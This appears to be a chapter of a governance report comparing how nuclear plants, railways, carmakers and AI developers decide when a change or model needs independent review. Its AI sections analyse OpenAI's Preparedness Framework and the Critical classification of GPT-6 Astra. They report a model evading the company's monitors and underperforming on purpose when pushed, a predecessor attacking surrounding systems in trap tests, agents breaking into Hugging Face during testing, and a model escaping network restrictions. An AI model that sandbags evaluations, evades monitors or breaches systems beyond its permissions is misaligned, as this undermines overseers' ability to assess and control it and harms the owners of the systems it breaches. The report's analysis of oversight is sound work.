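The San Onofre plant in southern California had two working reactors, each with two steam generators. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them. The tube walls are also one of the barriers that keep radioactive material inside the plant. San Onofre's original generators were wearing out, and in 2004 its owner, Southern California Edison, hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build four new ones. Edison expected the project to cost about $680 million.

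The new generators had the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, and the bars that limit vibration were designed differently. In June 2006 Edison told the Commission it intended to replace the generators under 10 CFR 50.59. It obtained approval for some related changes to the technical specifications but concluded that the replacement itself needed no amendment. This was normal practice. Of the 65 plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under the rule since 1989, and six had done so after an amendment.

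On 31 January 2012 a tube in Unit 3 began to leak, after the new generators had run for about 11 months. The leak was small, and Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public at 0.00005 millirem, compared with a yearly limit of 100. But more than 100 tubes had worn against each other, and eight later failed pressure tests, so they might have failed in some accidents. Edison closed both reactors permanently in June 2013.

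Members of Congress and campaigners asked how a plant could replace such large components without the regulator's approval. The Commission's inspector general then examined how its staff had overseen the screening.

### What the screening left out

The new generators changed at least 14 of the calculation methods listed in the plant's safety report. Edison's screening did not mention them, so nobody had recorded whether any of them was a departure that needed approval.

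Edison did evaluate one change of method, the replacement of the computer program ANSYS with ABAQUS, but applied the wrong test. It treated the change as an adjustment within a method instead of a switch to a different one. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), by three senior Commission officials, explains that the regulator recorded a minor violation because there was "no reasonable likelihood" that the change would ever require approval. The Office of the Inspector General was less satisfied, because inspectors had relied on the Commission's approval of the new method for similar applications at other plants, while the rule concerns the intended application.

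Officials disagreed about whether Edison had needed an amendment. The leader of the inspection team sent after the leak thought it had not, based on what the Commission had reviewed, but acknowledged that the team's sampling could have missed something. The acting head of the reactor regulation office said he could not tell, because of possible gaps in what Edison had screened. A former deputy head of the regional office said that, in hindsight, Edison should have applied for one. Dapas and colleagues later maintained that Edison's conclusion was consistent with the rule. Some questions about the screening can no longer be answered from the available information, so the dispute may never be settled.

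The Commission had two chances to notice the gaps. In 2009 its inspectors selected 35 items at San Onofre, including the screening and evaluation for Unit 2's generators, and agreed that none had needed an amendment. If the plant screened changes at the average rate, its two units had produced about 2,900 screenings and evaluations in three years, so the inspectors looked at roughly 1 percent. They did not examine the generator package closely enough, and the main inspector said he might have probed further with the experience he had since gained. Workers were starting to install the generators around the time of the inspection, so a serious objection would have been very expensive.

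The second chance was the paperwork that plants send to headquarters. Project managers there were supposed to review each update of a plant's safety report within 90 days and consider the plant's list of changes at the same time. The inspector general checked 21 recent updates and found that project managers had reviewed five on time and nine over a year after receiving them. Only two of the reviews mentioned the lists of changes. One project manager thought a different group at headquarters read those lists, and another thought the regional inspectors used them. This case fits Sagan's argument that each guard may relax because others are on duty.

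### Did the screening cause the tube wear?

The investigations did not establish that errors in Edison's screening caused the tube damage. The flow of steam and water made the U-shaped bends of the tubes vibrate and rub against each other. Because of a design error, conditions inside the generators were more severe than the designers had predicted. Dapas and colleagues argue that Edison could not have considered this error in the screening because it had not recognised it. A perfect screening would have listed the 14 methods but would still have started from the wrong predictions.

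The official explanation for the failure involves a different rule, which requires US plants to have someone other than the original designer check a design (personal independence, in the terms used earlier). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that Edison had failed to verify the generators' design adequately. When it later inspected Mitsubishi, it cited weaknesses in how the company's design sections coordinated their work, and linked such weaknesses to the San Onofre failures. The designers may therefore have needed better cross-functional review at least as much as another independent check.

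A correct screening would have led to an amendment review and given the regulator a chance to find the error, but nobody can say how likely it was to do so. The former deputy head of the regional office believed that the design was fundamentally flawed and that the Commission would not have approved it, but he said this after the tubes had failed. An amendment review would have brought in outside specialists before the generators were installed. They might have questioned the predicted flow, or they might have accepted Mitsubishi's figures, as Edison did.

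Campaigners also suspected that Edison had designed the generators to stay within the rule and avoid scrutiny. The Commission's staff see nothing wrong with that, and the industry guidance they endorse lets a plant redesign a change so that it no longer needs approval. They argue that a change which meets none of the criteria adds at most a minimal risk. That is reasonable when the redesign removes the hazard that triggered the criterion, but less reassuring when the company making the change also applies the criteria and leaves out 14 methods.

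### How European railways decide what is significant

The EU rule for railways gives the company making a change even more discretion. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) covers technical changes, changes in how trains run and reorganisations that could affect operations or maintenance. The company that proposes the change, which may be a train operator, a track owner, a maintenance company or a manufacturer, first decides whether it affects safety. If it does, and no national rule settles the matter, the company uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is "significant", based on:

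1. the credible worst case if the system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it;
2. how new the change is, to the industry or to the company;
3. how complex it is;
4. whether the company can monitor it once it is in place;
5. whether the company can reverse it;
6. what it adds to other recent changes to the same system that the company judged not significant.

A company can get around any screening rule by dividing a large change into small ones and approving each separately. The sixth criterion addresses this. The regulation gives no weights or cut-offs for the six criteria, so two competent companies could reach different answers about the same change.

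A significant change must go through a prescribed risk assessment, and an independent assessment body must check both the process and its results. For a change that is not significant, the company only has to keep documents that justify the decision. *10 years of experience from using the CSMRA* (2021), a set of answers published by the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), points out that the company must still control the risks. It does so by its own methods and without the assessment body.

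*Report on the Return of EXperience (REX)* (Jovicic, 2018), written for the EU Agency for Railways, states that less than 5 percent of changes are called significant. The Agency consulted 115 safety authorities, certification bodies and assessment bodies, but only 38 replied. About half of the national safety authorities sent nothing, although the regulation obliges them to help. The figure is therefore rough and may hide large differences between countries.

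Most changes on a railway are minor, so a low percentage does not show that companies are evading the rule. US nuclear plants send an even smaller share of their screened changes to a full evaluation. But Jovicic notes that experts in railway risk assessment are scarce, and a company that cannot find any has a reason to keep classifying changes as non-significant that has little to do with risk. Busch, Gjonnes and Tveraaen (2017) report in *Common safety method or best practice* that some railway safety professionals see the method as something to avoid if possible, and that too much effort goes into deciding what counts as significant. Neither source estimates how many significant changes companies wrongly classified as non-significant.

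A "yes" also leads to a less independent review than the name "assessment body" suggests. The company usually appoints the body, which may be part of the company if it is accredited or officially recognised as competent and independent. The body acts as an adviser, because the company decides whether and how to act on its report, though it must justify in writing any part it disagrees with. When a new vehicle or other major part of the railway needs official authorisation, the safety authority cannot demand further checks unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk.

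National safety authorities supervise how companies apply the regulation, and each operator and track owner must include a synthesis of its significance decisions in its annual safety report. These syntheses can show, for example, that one company classified 2 percent of its changes as significant while its neighbour classified 10 percent, a difference worth questioning. They are unlikely to reveal that a particular change was wrongly classified as not significant.

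In 2018 the Agency found no reason to revise the method urgently and recommended more training instead. In its slides for SaRS's *Q&A Panel session on lessons learned from 10 years of using Reg. 402/2013* (2021), it said that only 10 to 15 percent of stakeholders had good experience of the method. By February 2025 it considered a new mandate necessary to review this method and four others (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025, *CSM Review vision document*).

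### Cars and process plants

The car industry's standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, handles the first classification differently. A carmaker's team lists hazards, such as unintended braking, and rates each one for how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. If the ratings are low enough, the hazard gets no level and needs only the carmaker's ordinary quality control.

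Much of the later scrutiny depends on this classification. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association, describes a functional safety assessment for the higher levels, with assessors who are more independent as the level rises. A team that wrongly assigns no level to a hazard could therefore avoid the assessment. It might make that mistake by assuming that nearly all drivers would cope, much as Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds.

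The 2018 edition of the standard appears to close this gap by requiring an independent review of every hazard analysis, even if no hazard gets a level. It also appears to require the same high degree of independence in every case, with a reviewer from outside the project's management and budget. The reviewer can still be an employee of the carmaker. Under this rule, a second person would check the assumption about drivers before the low class took effect. The review would not help if nobody had recognised that a component needed a hazard analysis.

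Process plants also use IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, which grades independence differently. For the design of a safety system, the required independence of the assessor rises with the system's safety integrity level. In the early stages, before that level is set, it depends on the possible consequences. An independent person is enough if the worst outcome is a minor injury, but a hazard that could kill very many people requires an independent organisation. A team therefore cannot reduce this scrutiny by arguing that an accident is unlikely, although it could still do so by underestimating how bad the accident would be.

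### AI tools that may not count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two routes to its "high-risk" class. Under one, an AI system that serves as a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, is high-risk if EU law already requires an outside body to assess that product. A mistake in classifying the product therefore carries over to the AI system.

The other route is a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and the management of critical infrastructure. Under Article 6, a provider may conclude that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or rights. The system must also do only a limited job, such as performing a narrow procedural task, preparing material for a human assessment, or improving the result of work a person has already finished. A listed system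 that profiles people is always high-risk.

As adopted, the Act requires the provider to write down this assessment before selling the system, enter the system in a public EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask. An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. A rival firm or a trade union could also look up a recruitment tool in the database and complain, though the entry gives only a short summary of the provider's reasons. Neither 10 CFR 50.59 nor the railway regulation requires a public entry for each decision that no independent review is needed.

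However, classifying a system as high-risk under the AI Act often doesn't lead to an independent review either. For most uses on the list, the provider checks its own compliance. Wrongly classifying a system as not high-risk mainly removes duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, which is still a serious loss.

Regulators of particular industries face a similar question about tools that only give advice. Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to a doctor is not a medical device if, among other conditions, it does not analyse medical images and the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation without relying primarily on the software. The developer normally makes this judgement itself and does not have to submit it to the Food and Drug Administration.

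This test rightly considers the doctor's role as well as the software, because a wrong suggestion does harm only when someone acts on it. But a doctor who can check a recommendation may not have time to. On the Australian children's ward described earlier, in nearly all the required double checks, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second. A developer who assumes that doctors will check independently should therefore have evidence from working doctors, and should look again after they have used the tool for a year and may have come to trust it.

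### What would catch a wrong "no"?

If regulators reviewed every screening, they would spend most of their time on trivial changes and might soon stop expecting to find anything. US nuclear plants produce about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year. At two hours each, reviewing them would take 98,000 hours, or about 58 full-time reviewers. A large agency could employ that many, but two hours would not be enough to find 14 missing methods in the paperwork for a steam generator. Plants would also have to wait for each answer, which would delay some safety improvements.

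Sampling costs much less, but it catches a wrong decision only if inspectors select that decision and recognise the error. At San Onofre they selected the right package and missed the problem, so spreading the same inspectors and hours over a larger sample might have done even worse. Dapas and colleagues decided against more inspection hours for these screenings because that would have meant cutting other inspections or increasing the budget. They chose more training and clearer guidance, and Edison's mistake over the two computer programs suggests that both were needed.

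The Commission's inspectors also choose the items they consider riskiest rather than a random sample. This is the better way to find serious mistakes, but it cannot measure how common mistakes are. In the example at the start of this section, 1.6 percent of the "no" decisions were wrong. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was lower than that, a regulator would need to examine about 190 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. It could do this once every few years for the industry as a whole.

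Publishing each decision that no independent review is needed requires even fewer resources, but it works only if somebody reads the entries. The Commission's project managers were late with 16 of the 21 updates they were supposed to read. Commercial secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn. San Onofre's safety report contained little detail about the design of its steam generators, because manufacturers generally treat their design criteria as proprietary. Publication is probably most useful where many companies face the same decision, because readers can then see when one company decides differently from the rest.

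Another option is a short list of changes that always get an independent review, whatever the company concludes. In the 25 years to 2014, 59 US plants replaced their steam generators, or two to three a year. Reviewing them all would have been a tiny task compared with 49,000 screenings, and would have included San Onofre's. But somebody has to write the list in advance, and a new kind of change may not be on it. MCAS used the aircraft's stabiliser in a way that nobody had listed.

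A rough calculation shows why the size of the possible loss should decide which changes go on the list. Let *q* be the chance that a change the company has cleared contains a serious flaw, *d* the chance that a reviewer would find it, *L* the loss it would cause and *c* the cost of the review. The review is worthwhile when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose *q* is 2 percent and *d* is 20 percent. A $1 million review then pays for itself if the loss could exceed $250 million. San Onofre's replacement project alone was expected to cost $680 million, and Edison also lost the use of two reactors. For a valve whose failure would cost $100,000, a review would be worth at most $400. The values of *q* and *d* are guesses, but they would have to be off by a large factor to reverse either conclusion.

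Regulators can also reduce the burden on a company that decides a review is needed. The railway regulation allows in-house assessment bodies, which gives up some independence but gives a company with its own experts less reason to avoid the review. A rule could also add a little work to a decision that no review is needed, by requiring someone outside the project to read and sign the screening. At San Onofre, an oversight board that reported to the plant's management reviewed evaluations. To catch changes that never reached evaluation, such a board would also need to read a share of the screenings and compare them with the safety report to see what they had left out.

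The Commission has moved some way towards a list. Dapas and colleagues concluded that 10 CFR 50.59 itself should not change, including for large components. But the Commission's staff began updating their inspection procedures to flag major modifications that technical experts might need to examine before the plant starts using them.

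## How do AI developers decide which risk level a model has reached?

Nuclear plants and railways classify much of their own equipment and many of their own changes, but they apply rules written by public authorities. The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly define the risk levels themselves, then test their own models and decide how to respond to the results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, which outline how each company would manage catastrophic risks. New laws increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements, so authorities can hold a company to standards it wrote itself.

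Staff decide a model's risk level by comparing test results and expert judgement with a written capability threshold. The level determines which safeguards the model needs.

### From test results to a level

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI assigns levels in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. For each model that the framework covers, the steps are these:

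1. Staff run automated tests. Each has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. They submit the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.
3. The group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, finds that it has not, or asks for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or an evaluation by an outside organisation.
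4. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how harm could still occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.
5. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes stricter conditions, and the company's leadership decides.

OpenAI describes the decision as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, so a test score does not settle the level by itself. The wording of the thresholds also makes some judgement unavoidable. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. It is also Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Two experts with the same test results could disagree about how many systems count as "many".

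The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI developers, urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Outsiders could more easily check whether a model had crossed a numerical threshold. But Anthropic would have to show that a given score corresponds to a given probability of harm, and it has no long record of accidents to estimate this from. A nuclear plant's thresholds also depend on a risk model, but that model draws on decades of data about pumps and valves.

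A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement in one of two ways. The first is to cut the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for example to four weeks, and sustain this for several months. After three months at that pace, the company would have produced about three new generations, so it could confirm the level only after its models had moved well past it. The second is an earlier sign, an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, but it is harder to measure.

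A dangerous ability outside the three areas gets no level. To get one, an ability must be measurable and offer a plausible route to severe harm that is new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and listed several abilities for further research, including acting for long periods without direction, hiding abilities during tests and undermining safeguards. These gaps resemble the failure modes that teams leave off their lists, but OpenAI disclosed them and gave its reasons. It partly covers the ability to act for long periods without direction by requiring a separate report on misalignment, the risk that the model itself takes harmful actions, for any model at High or Critical.

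### "Has reached" and "cannot rule out"

If reviewers ask whether a model has reached a threshold, whoever wants the higher risk class must show that the model has the ability. If the evidence is unclear, the model stays in the lower class. NASA used this rule for the Shuttle's robotic arm. If reviewers instead ask whether the company can rule out the ability, whoever wants the lower class must show that the model lacks it, and unclear evidence puts the model in the higher class.

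OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, states that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence. The framework gives this as an example of a safety margin OpenAI has applied, but does not commit the company to applying it every time.

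The cautious version suits these tests because a failed attempt to make a model do something dangerous may show only that the testers lacked the right tools. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Some of the automated tests are also designed only to help rule out a capability, so a high score does not establish that the model has it.

The two rules can put the same model at different levels, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one new model in ten is Critical, and the automated tests flag 90 percent of the Critical models and 20 percent of the others. A flagged model then has a 33 percent chance of being Critical, and a model with a low score has a 1.4 percent chance. The flagged model stays at High if staff must show that Critical is more likely than not, but moves up to Critical if they must bring the chance below 5 percent to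 rule it out. The formula in the Shuttle section gives a 5 percent limit if wrongly leaving a model at High is 19 times as bad as wrongly moving it to Critical.

Suppose experts then spend several weeks trying to build working attacks with the flagged model, and that such attempts succeed with 80 percent of Critical models and 5 percent of others. If the experts succeed with this one, the chance that it is Critical rises from 33 to 89 percent, and both rules give the same result.

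Ruling something out also requires a test that the model cannot fool. If models could hide their abilities so well that the tests flagged only half of the Critical ones, a low score would still leave a 6.5 percent chance that the model was Critical, which is above the 5 percent limit. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which the company placed at Critical, could underperform on purpose without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This does not show that Astra would do so unprompted, and OpenAI found it less likely than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security restrictions. In its framework, OpenAI asks testers either to find a method that overcomes the deception or to assume a conservative upper limit on the model's ability.

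The cautious rule can also fill the top class, as happened with the Shuttle's critical items. Once every new model scores near-perfectly on the existing tests, those tests can no longer rule out the Critical level, and every model is classified as Critical unless the company pays for harder tests. The developer would then have an incentive to go back to asking whether the model "has reached" the threshold.

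### Who decides at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership can act without the group's participation, and the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's words.

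The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not require the committee to approve a release, so the committee might review a model after customers have started using it.

The table compares this arrangement with the one for reclassifying equipment at US nuclear plants.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 framework | US nuclear plant, 2004 rule |
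|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the class | Staff report the test results, and the Safety Advisory Group makes a finding | The plant's engineers and risk analysts |
| Which disciplines sit | A "diversity of perspectives", with no list | Risk assessment, safety analysis, operation, design engineering, system engineering |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designated person | The plant's panel, by simple majority if necessary |
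| Who can block | The board can reverse a decision | The regulator can refuse the method, but does not approve each class |
| What becomes public | For major releases, the tests, the results and the reasons, with redactions | The method, through a licence amendment |

The nuclear rule is more specific about who must serve on the review panel, and it limits the panel's freedom to lower a safety classification. OpenAI's leadership has no comparable restriction. The company's advisory group is cross-functional, but it is not managerially or financially independent of the chief executive, who also has to weigh the cost of a delay.

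The Future of Life Institute recommends removing leadership's ability to override the group, which would let the group block decisions instead of only advising on them. This would probably help most when the group is right and the company is in a hurry, although a chief executive who disliked its decisions could still replace its members within a year. There is also a case for a single decision-maker, which the National Research Council committee wanted NASA to have for the Shuttle's critical items.

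Outsiders can more easily hold a single decision-maker to account if they can see the advice that person received. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees may ask for a summary. The company promises to give the public its reasons for a release but does not have to publish the group's recommendation, so outsiders cannot tell whether leadership has ever overruled the group.

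### How Astra became Critical

Astra's classification is the first example of the process at its highest level. OpenAI released the model 27 days after doubts arose.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on cybersecurity | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out Critical | OpenAI pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security rules, and monitors all uses in which the model acts as an agent |
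| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training, and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | No new finding | OpenAI restarts the large run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | OpenAI declares the safeguards sufficient, and limits the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers |
| 3 September | Astra is Critical | OpenAI releases the model |

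OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its first conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

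Over the next three weeks, OpenAI collected evidence of the ability itself. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so staff built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then gave Astra a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks.

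OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra met the threshold. The published results are strong, but they cover only one browser and one operating system in detail, while the threshold refers to many critical systems and flaws of every severity. Experts therefore had to judge whether the results were sufficient, and they chose the stricter class. If they were wrong, some security researchers had to wait unnecessarily for a useful tool.

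OpenAI also announced in the same post that it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The evidence for this judgement deserves at least as much scrutiny, because a mistake would expose the public to harm. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor. It did not refuse the other requests, about one in 12, so stopping those depended on other safeguards such as automated filters.

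Staff also built traps to see whether a model given a very difficult task would attack the systems around it instead. The previous model tried this in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The post does not give the number of tests, which matters because even after 100 tests without an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. But two days later OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. It also reported that when researchers told Astra to carry out sabotage, the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors, which are among the safeguards the release depended on.

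The Critical class restricted access to some of Astra's abilities but did not prevent its release. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI went further on 5 November by giving a small group of vetted customers a model made specifically to find and exploit security flaws. It rated that model Critical, up from High for the previous model in the series.

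None of OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September mentions the Safety Advisory Group. The group may well have reviewed every step, but the public record does not show what it recommended or who accepted the remaining risk.

### Did the rules require a halt?

If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version specifies security controls for High models but not for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it before OpenAI had done so.

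On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, because it had previously treated doubtful models as over the threshold and had not published the standard that would have allowed work to continue. It paused only some of the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes smaller training runs and evaluations that continued while the largest run was on hold.

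OpenAI's actions also fit a more lenient reading. It had not yet assigned the class in August, and the framework requires it to specify a standard but not to publish it. Its stricter rules on isolation, network access and monitoring could count as that standard, since it stopped the Astra work that did not meet them. Stopping all work would also have stopped the safety tests, which OpenAI said it was moving to the new secure environments first.

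The lenient reading is workable, but it lets the company set the standard after learning that it needs one. A plant under the 2004 nuclear rule must get its method approved before using it. If OpenAI had published the Critical controls in 2025, anyone could have compared them with what the company did in August 2026.

The cautious wording still had an effect. OpenAI imposed most of the restrictions when it could not rule out the ability, and it lifted the largest one four days before announcing that Astra had the ability. If it had waited for proof, those weeks of development would have gone ahead under the old controls.

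### The dispute over the Preparedness team

When OpenAI introduced its framework in December 2023, the Preparedness team was responsible for evaluating models and the Safety Advisory Group for reviewing the team's work, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. In August 2026, while OpenAI was assessing Astra, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Its work went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, according to the report. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public.

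On 18 August, OpenAI denied disbanding its preparedness team. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget apologised for the first version of its article, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and said it now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but left the original text in place and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

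In both accounts, different leaders now handle different risks. The accounts differ on whether those leaders still form a team, and perhaps on whom they report to. If they report to the head of safety, they keep some managerial independence from the people who want to release the model. They would have less independence if, as The Next Web described, they are senior people inside the teams that ship the product.

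Dividing the work by subject lets specialists work beside the engineers, where they learn about problems sooner. It also avoids relying on a central team, which can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on. But some risks span more than one subject. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could get around the company's controls, and so undermine its efforts to track every other risk. A cybersecurity specialist and a self-improvement specialist might each notice only part of this risk. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the two abilities together, provided the reports it receives cover the combination.

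The Next Web proposed testing the new arrangement by whether OpenAI announced its next pause itself or somebody else discovered it. OpenAI announced Astra's designation as Critical after the reorganisation, and it later disclosed another halt in its training. These are good signs, though this test would not reveal cases where OpenAI should have paused and didn't.

### Models that customers never use

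A company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. In July 2026, during an internal test of cyber abilities, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not yet released at least one of the models involved. Astra was not involved.

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers some internal use. It applies to agents that only employees use if the agents are a substantial advance in capability, and to models still in development if the company forecasts a severe risk at that stage. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model. For a model that reaches the High level in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", but a test does not clearly count as deployment at any scale.

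Developers who test a model before classifying and protecting it also assume that the testing is safe. This is true for a valve on a test bench, but an AI agent that staff have asked to show how well it can attack computers may do damage during the test meant to determine its risk level.

OpenAI had monitoring that might have caught the agents earlier, but it was not using it on them. The company said it had focused on the uses it considered riskiest, frontier training and everyday use by its own staff, and had not covered every run in which a model had tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a blunter explanation, that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Under either explanation, someone had screened these runs and decided they did not need full protection, and nobody had checked that decision. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on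 its public products and found that they would probably have prevented the break-in, which means that outside customers were using models under better protection than the company's own testers.

In August, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the rule covers all use with tools. When the monitoring system raises its most serious alarm, staff now have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Someone still has to judge whether an unfinished model is as capable as Sol, which is the kind of estimate that Pachocki said the company had got wrong.

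Astra also had to pass an evaluation of its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, before employees could use it. OpenAI said in November that it now monitored all internal use that involves tools. These steps protect people outside the company earlier than a pre-release review would.

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's legal framework, has a narrower scope. It applies OpenAI's risk assessment to released models, and to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight. Its threshold for serious harm is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It describes its top level for cyberattacks in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level. A model could therefore be subject to one framework, both or neither,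 depending on who uses it and what it might do.

### A framework under revision

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, meant to bring the new safeguards together and reflect more capable models. In May, when it published the legal document, the company had still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). It does not appear to have issued a new version by mid-November, so the latest seems to be the April 2025 text, with no published controls for Critical models.

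Meanwhile, OpenAI was making important decisions on other grounds. On 20 September, a research model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

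Neither decision required anyone to find that a model had crossed a new capability threshold. A model could be no more capable than Astra but less safe to release because it follows instructions less reliably. Capability levels don't capture that difference, and OpenAI now uses other tools to assess it, such as safety cases and stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. The Nimrod's safety case failed because nobody read it properly, so the value of OpenAI's safety cases will depend heavily on who reviews them.

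OpenAI was vague in November about how it reviews its determinations of whether a model's combined protections are sufficient at each stage. It wrote that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group was responsible for assessing whether protections were sufficient for every release in scope, so "may" is a weaker commitment if OpenAI meant it literally.

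The framework may still apply, since a general description in a blog post doesn't repeal it. The post covers research, internal use and release together, and the group probably could not examine every experiment, so "may" could mean that some decisions go to the group and others don't. But OpenAI has not explained which determinations the group must see. If staff choose, their choice is another screening decision, with the same weakness as those at San Onofre. Two days before the post, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside, which may catch some of what the group is not shown.

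### When competitors do not stop

The usefulness of a risk level depends on the action that follows it, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has weakened the link between the two. It had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026 in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios reports that Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

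The argument against pausing assumes that the developer who pauses is more careful than those who would overtake it, and that its pause would not lead anyone else to slow down. Every developer is likely to believe the first assumption about itself. If either assumption is false, continuing adds risk without preventing any. The argument is stronger for a company whose competitors match its capabilities but are months behind on safety than for one whose competitors take similar precautions.

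The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change to make its commitments credible again. The institute also credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework, solid tests of dangerous abilities, a commitment to outside audits and more openness than its rivals. Anthropic could therefore be classifying its models well while promising less about how it will act on the results.

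OpenAI adopted a similar exception in 2025, with more conditions. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful competitor, but two developers could still lower their safeguards in small steps in response to each other.

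Both companies' provisions change what a risk level requires without changing the model's classification. This is at least more transparent than lowering the classification, because a developer that keeps a model at Critical and openly relaxes the safeguards has to defend that decision. It could avoid doing so by quietly concluding that the model doesn't quite meet the threshold.

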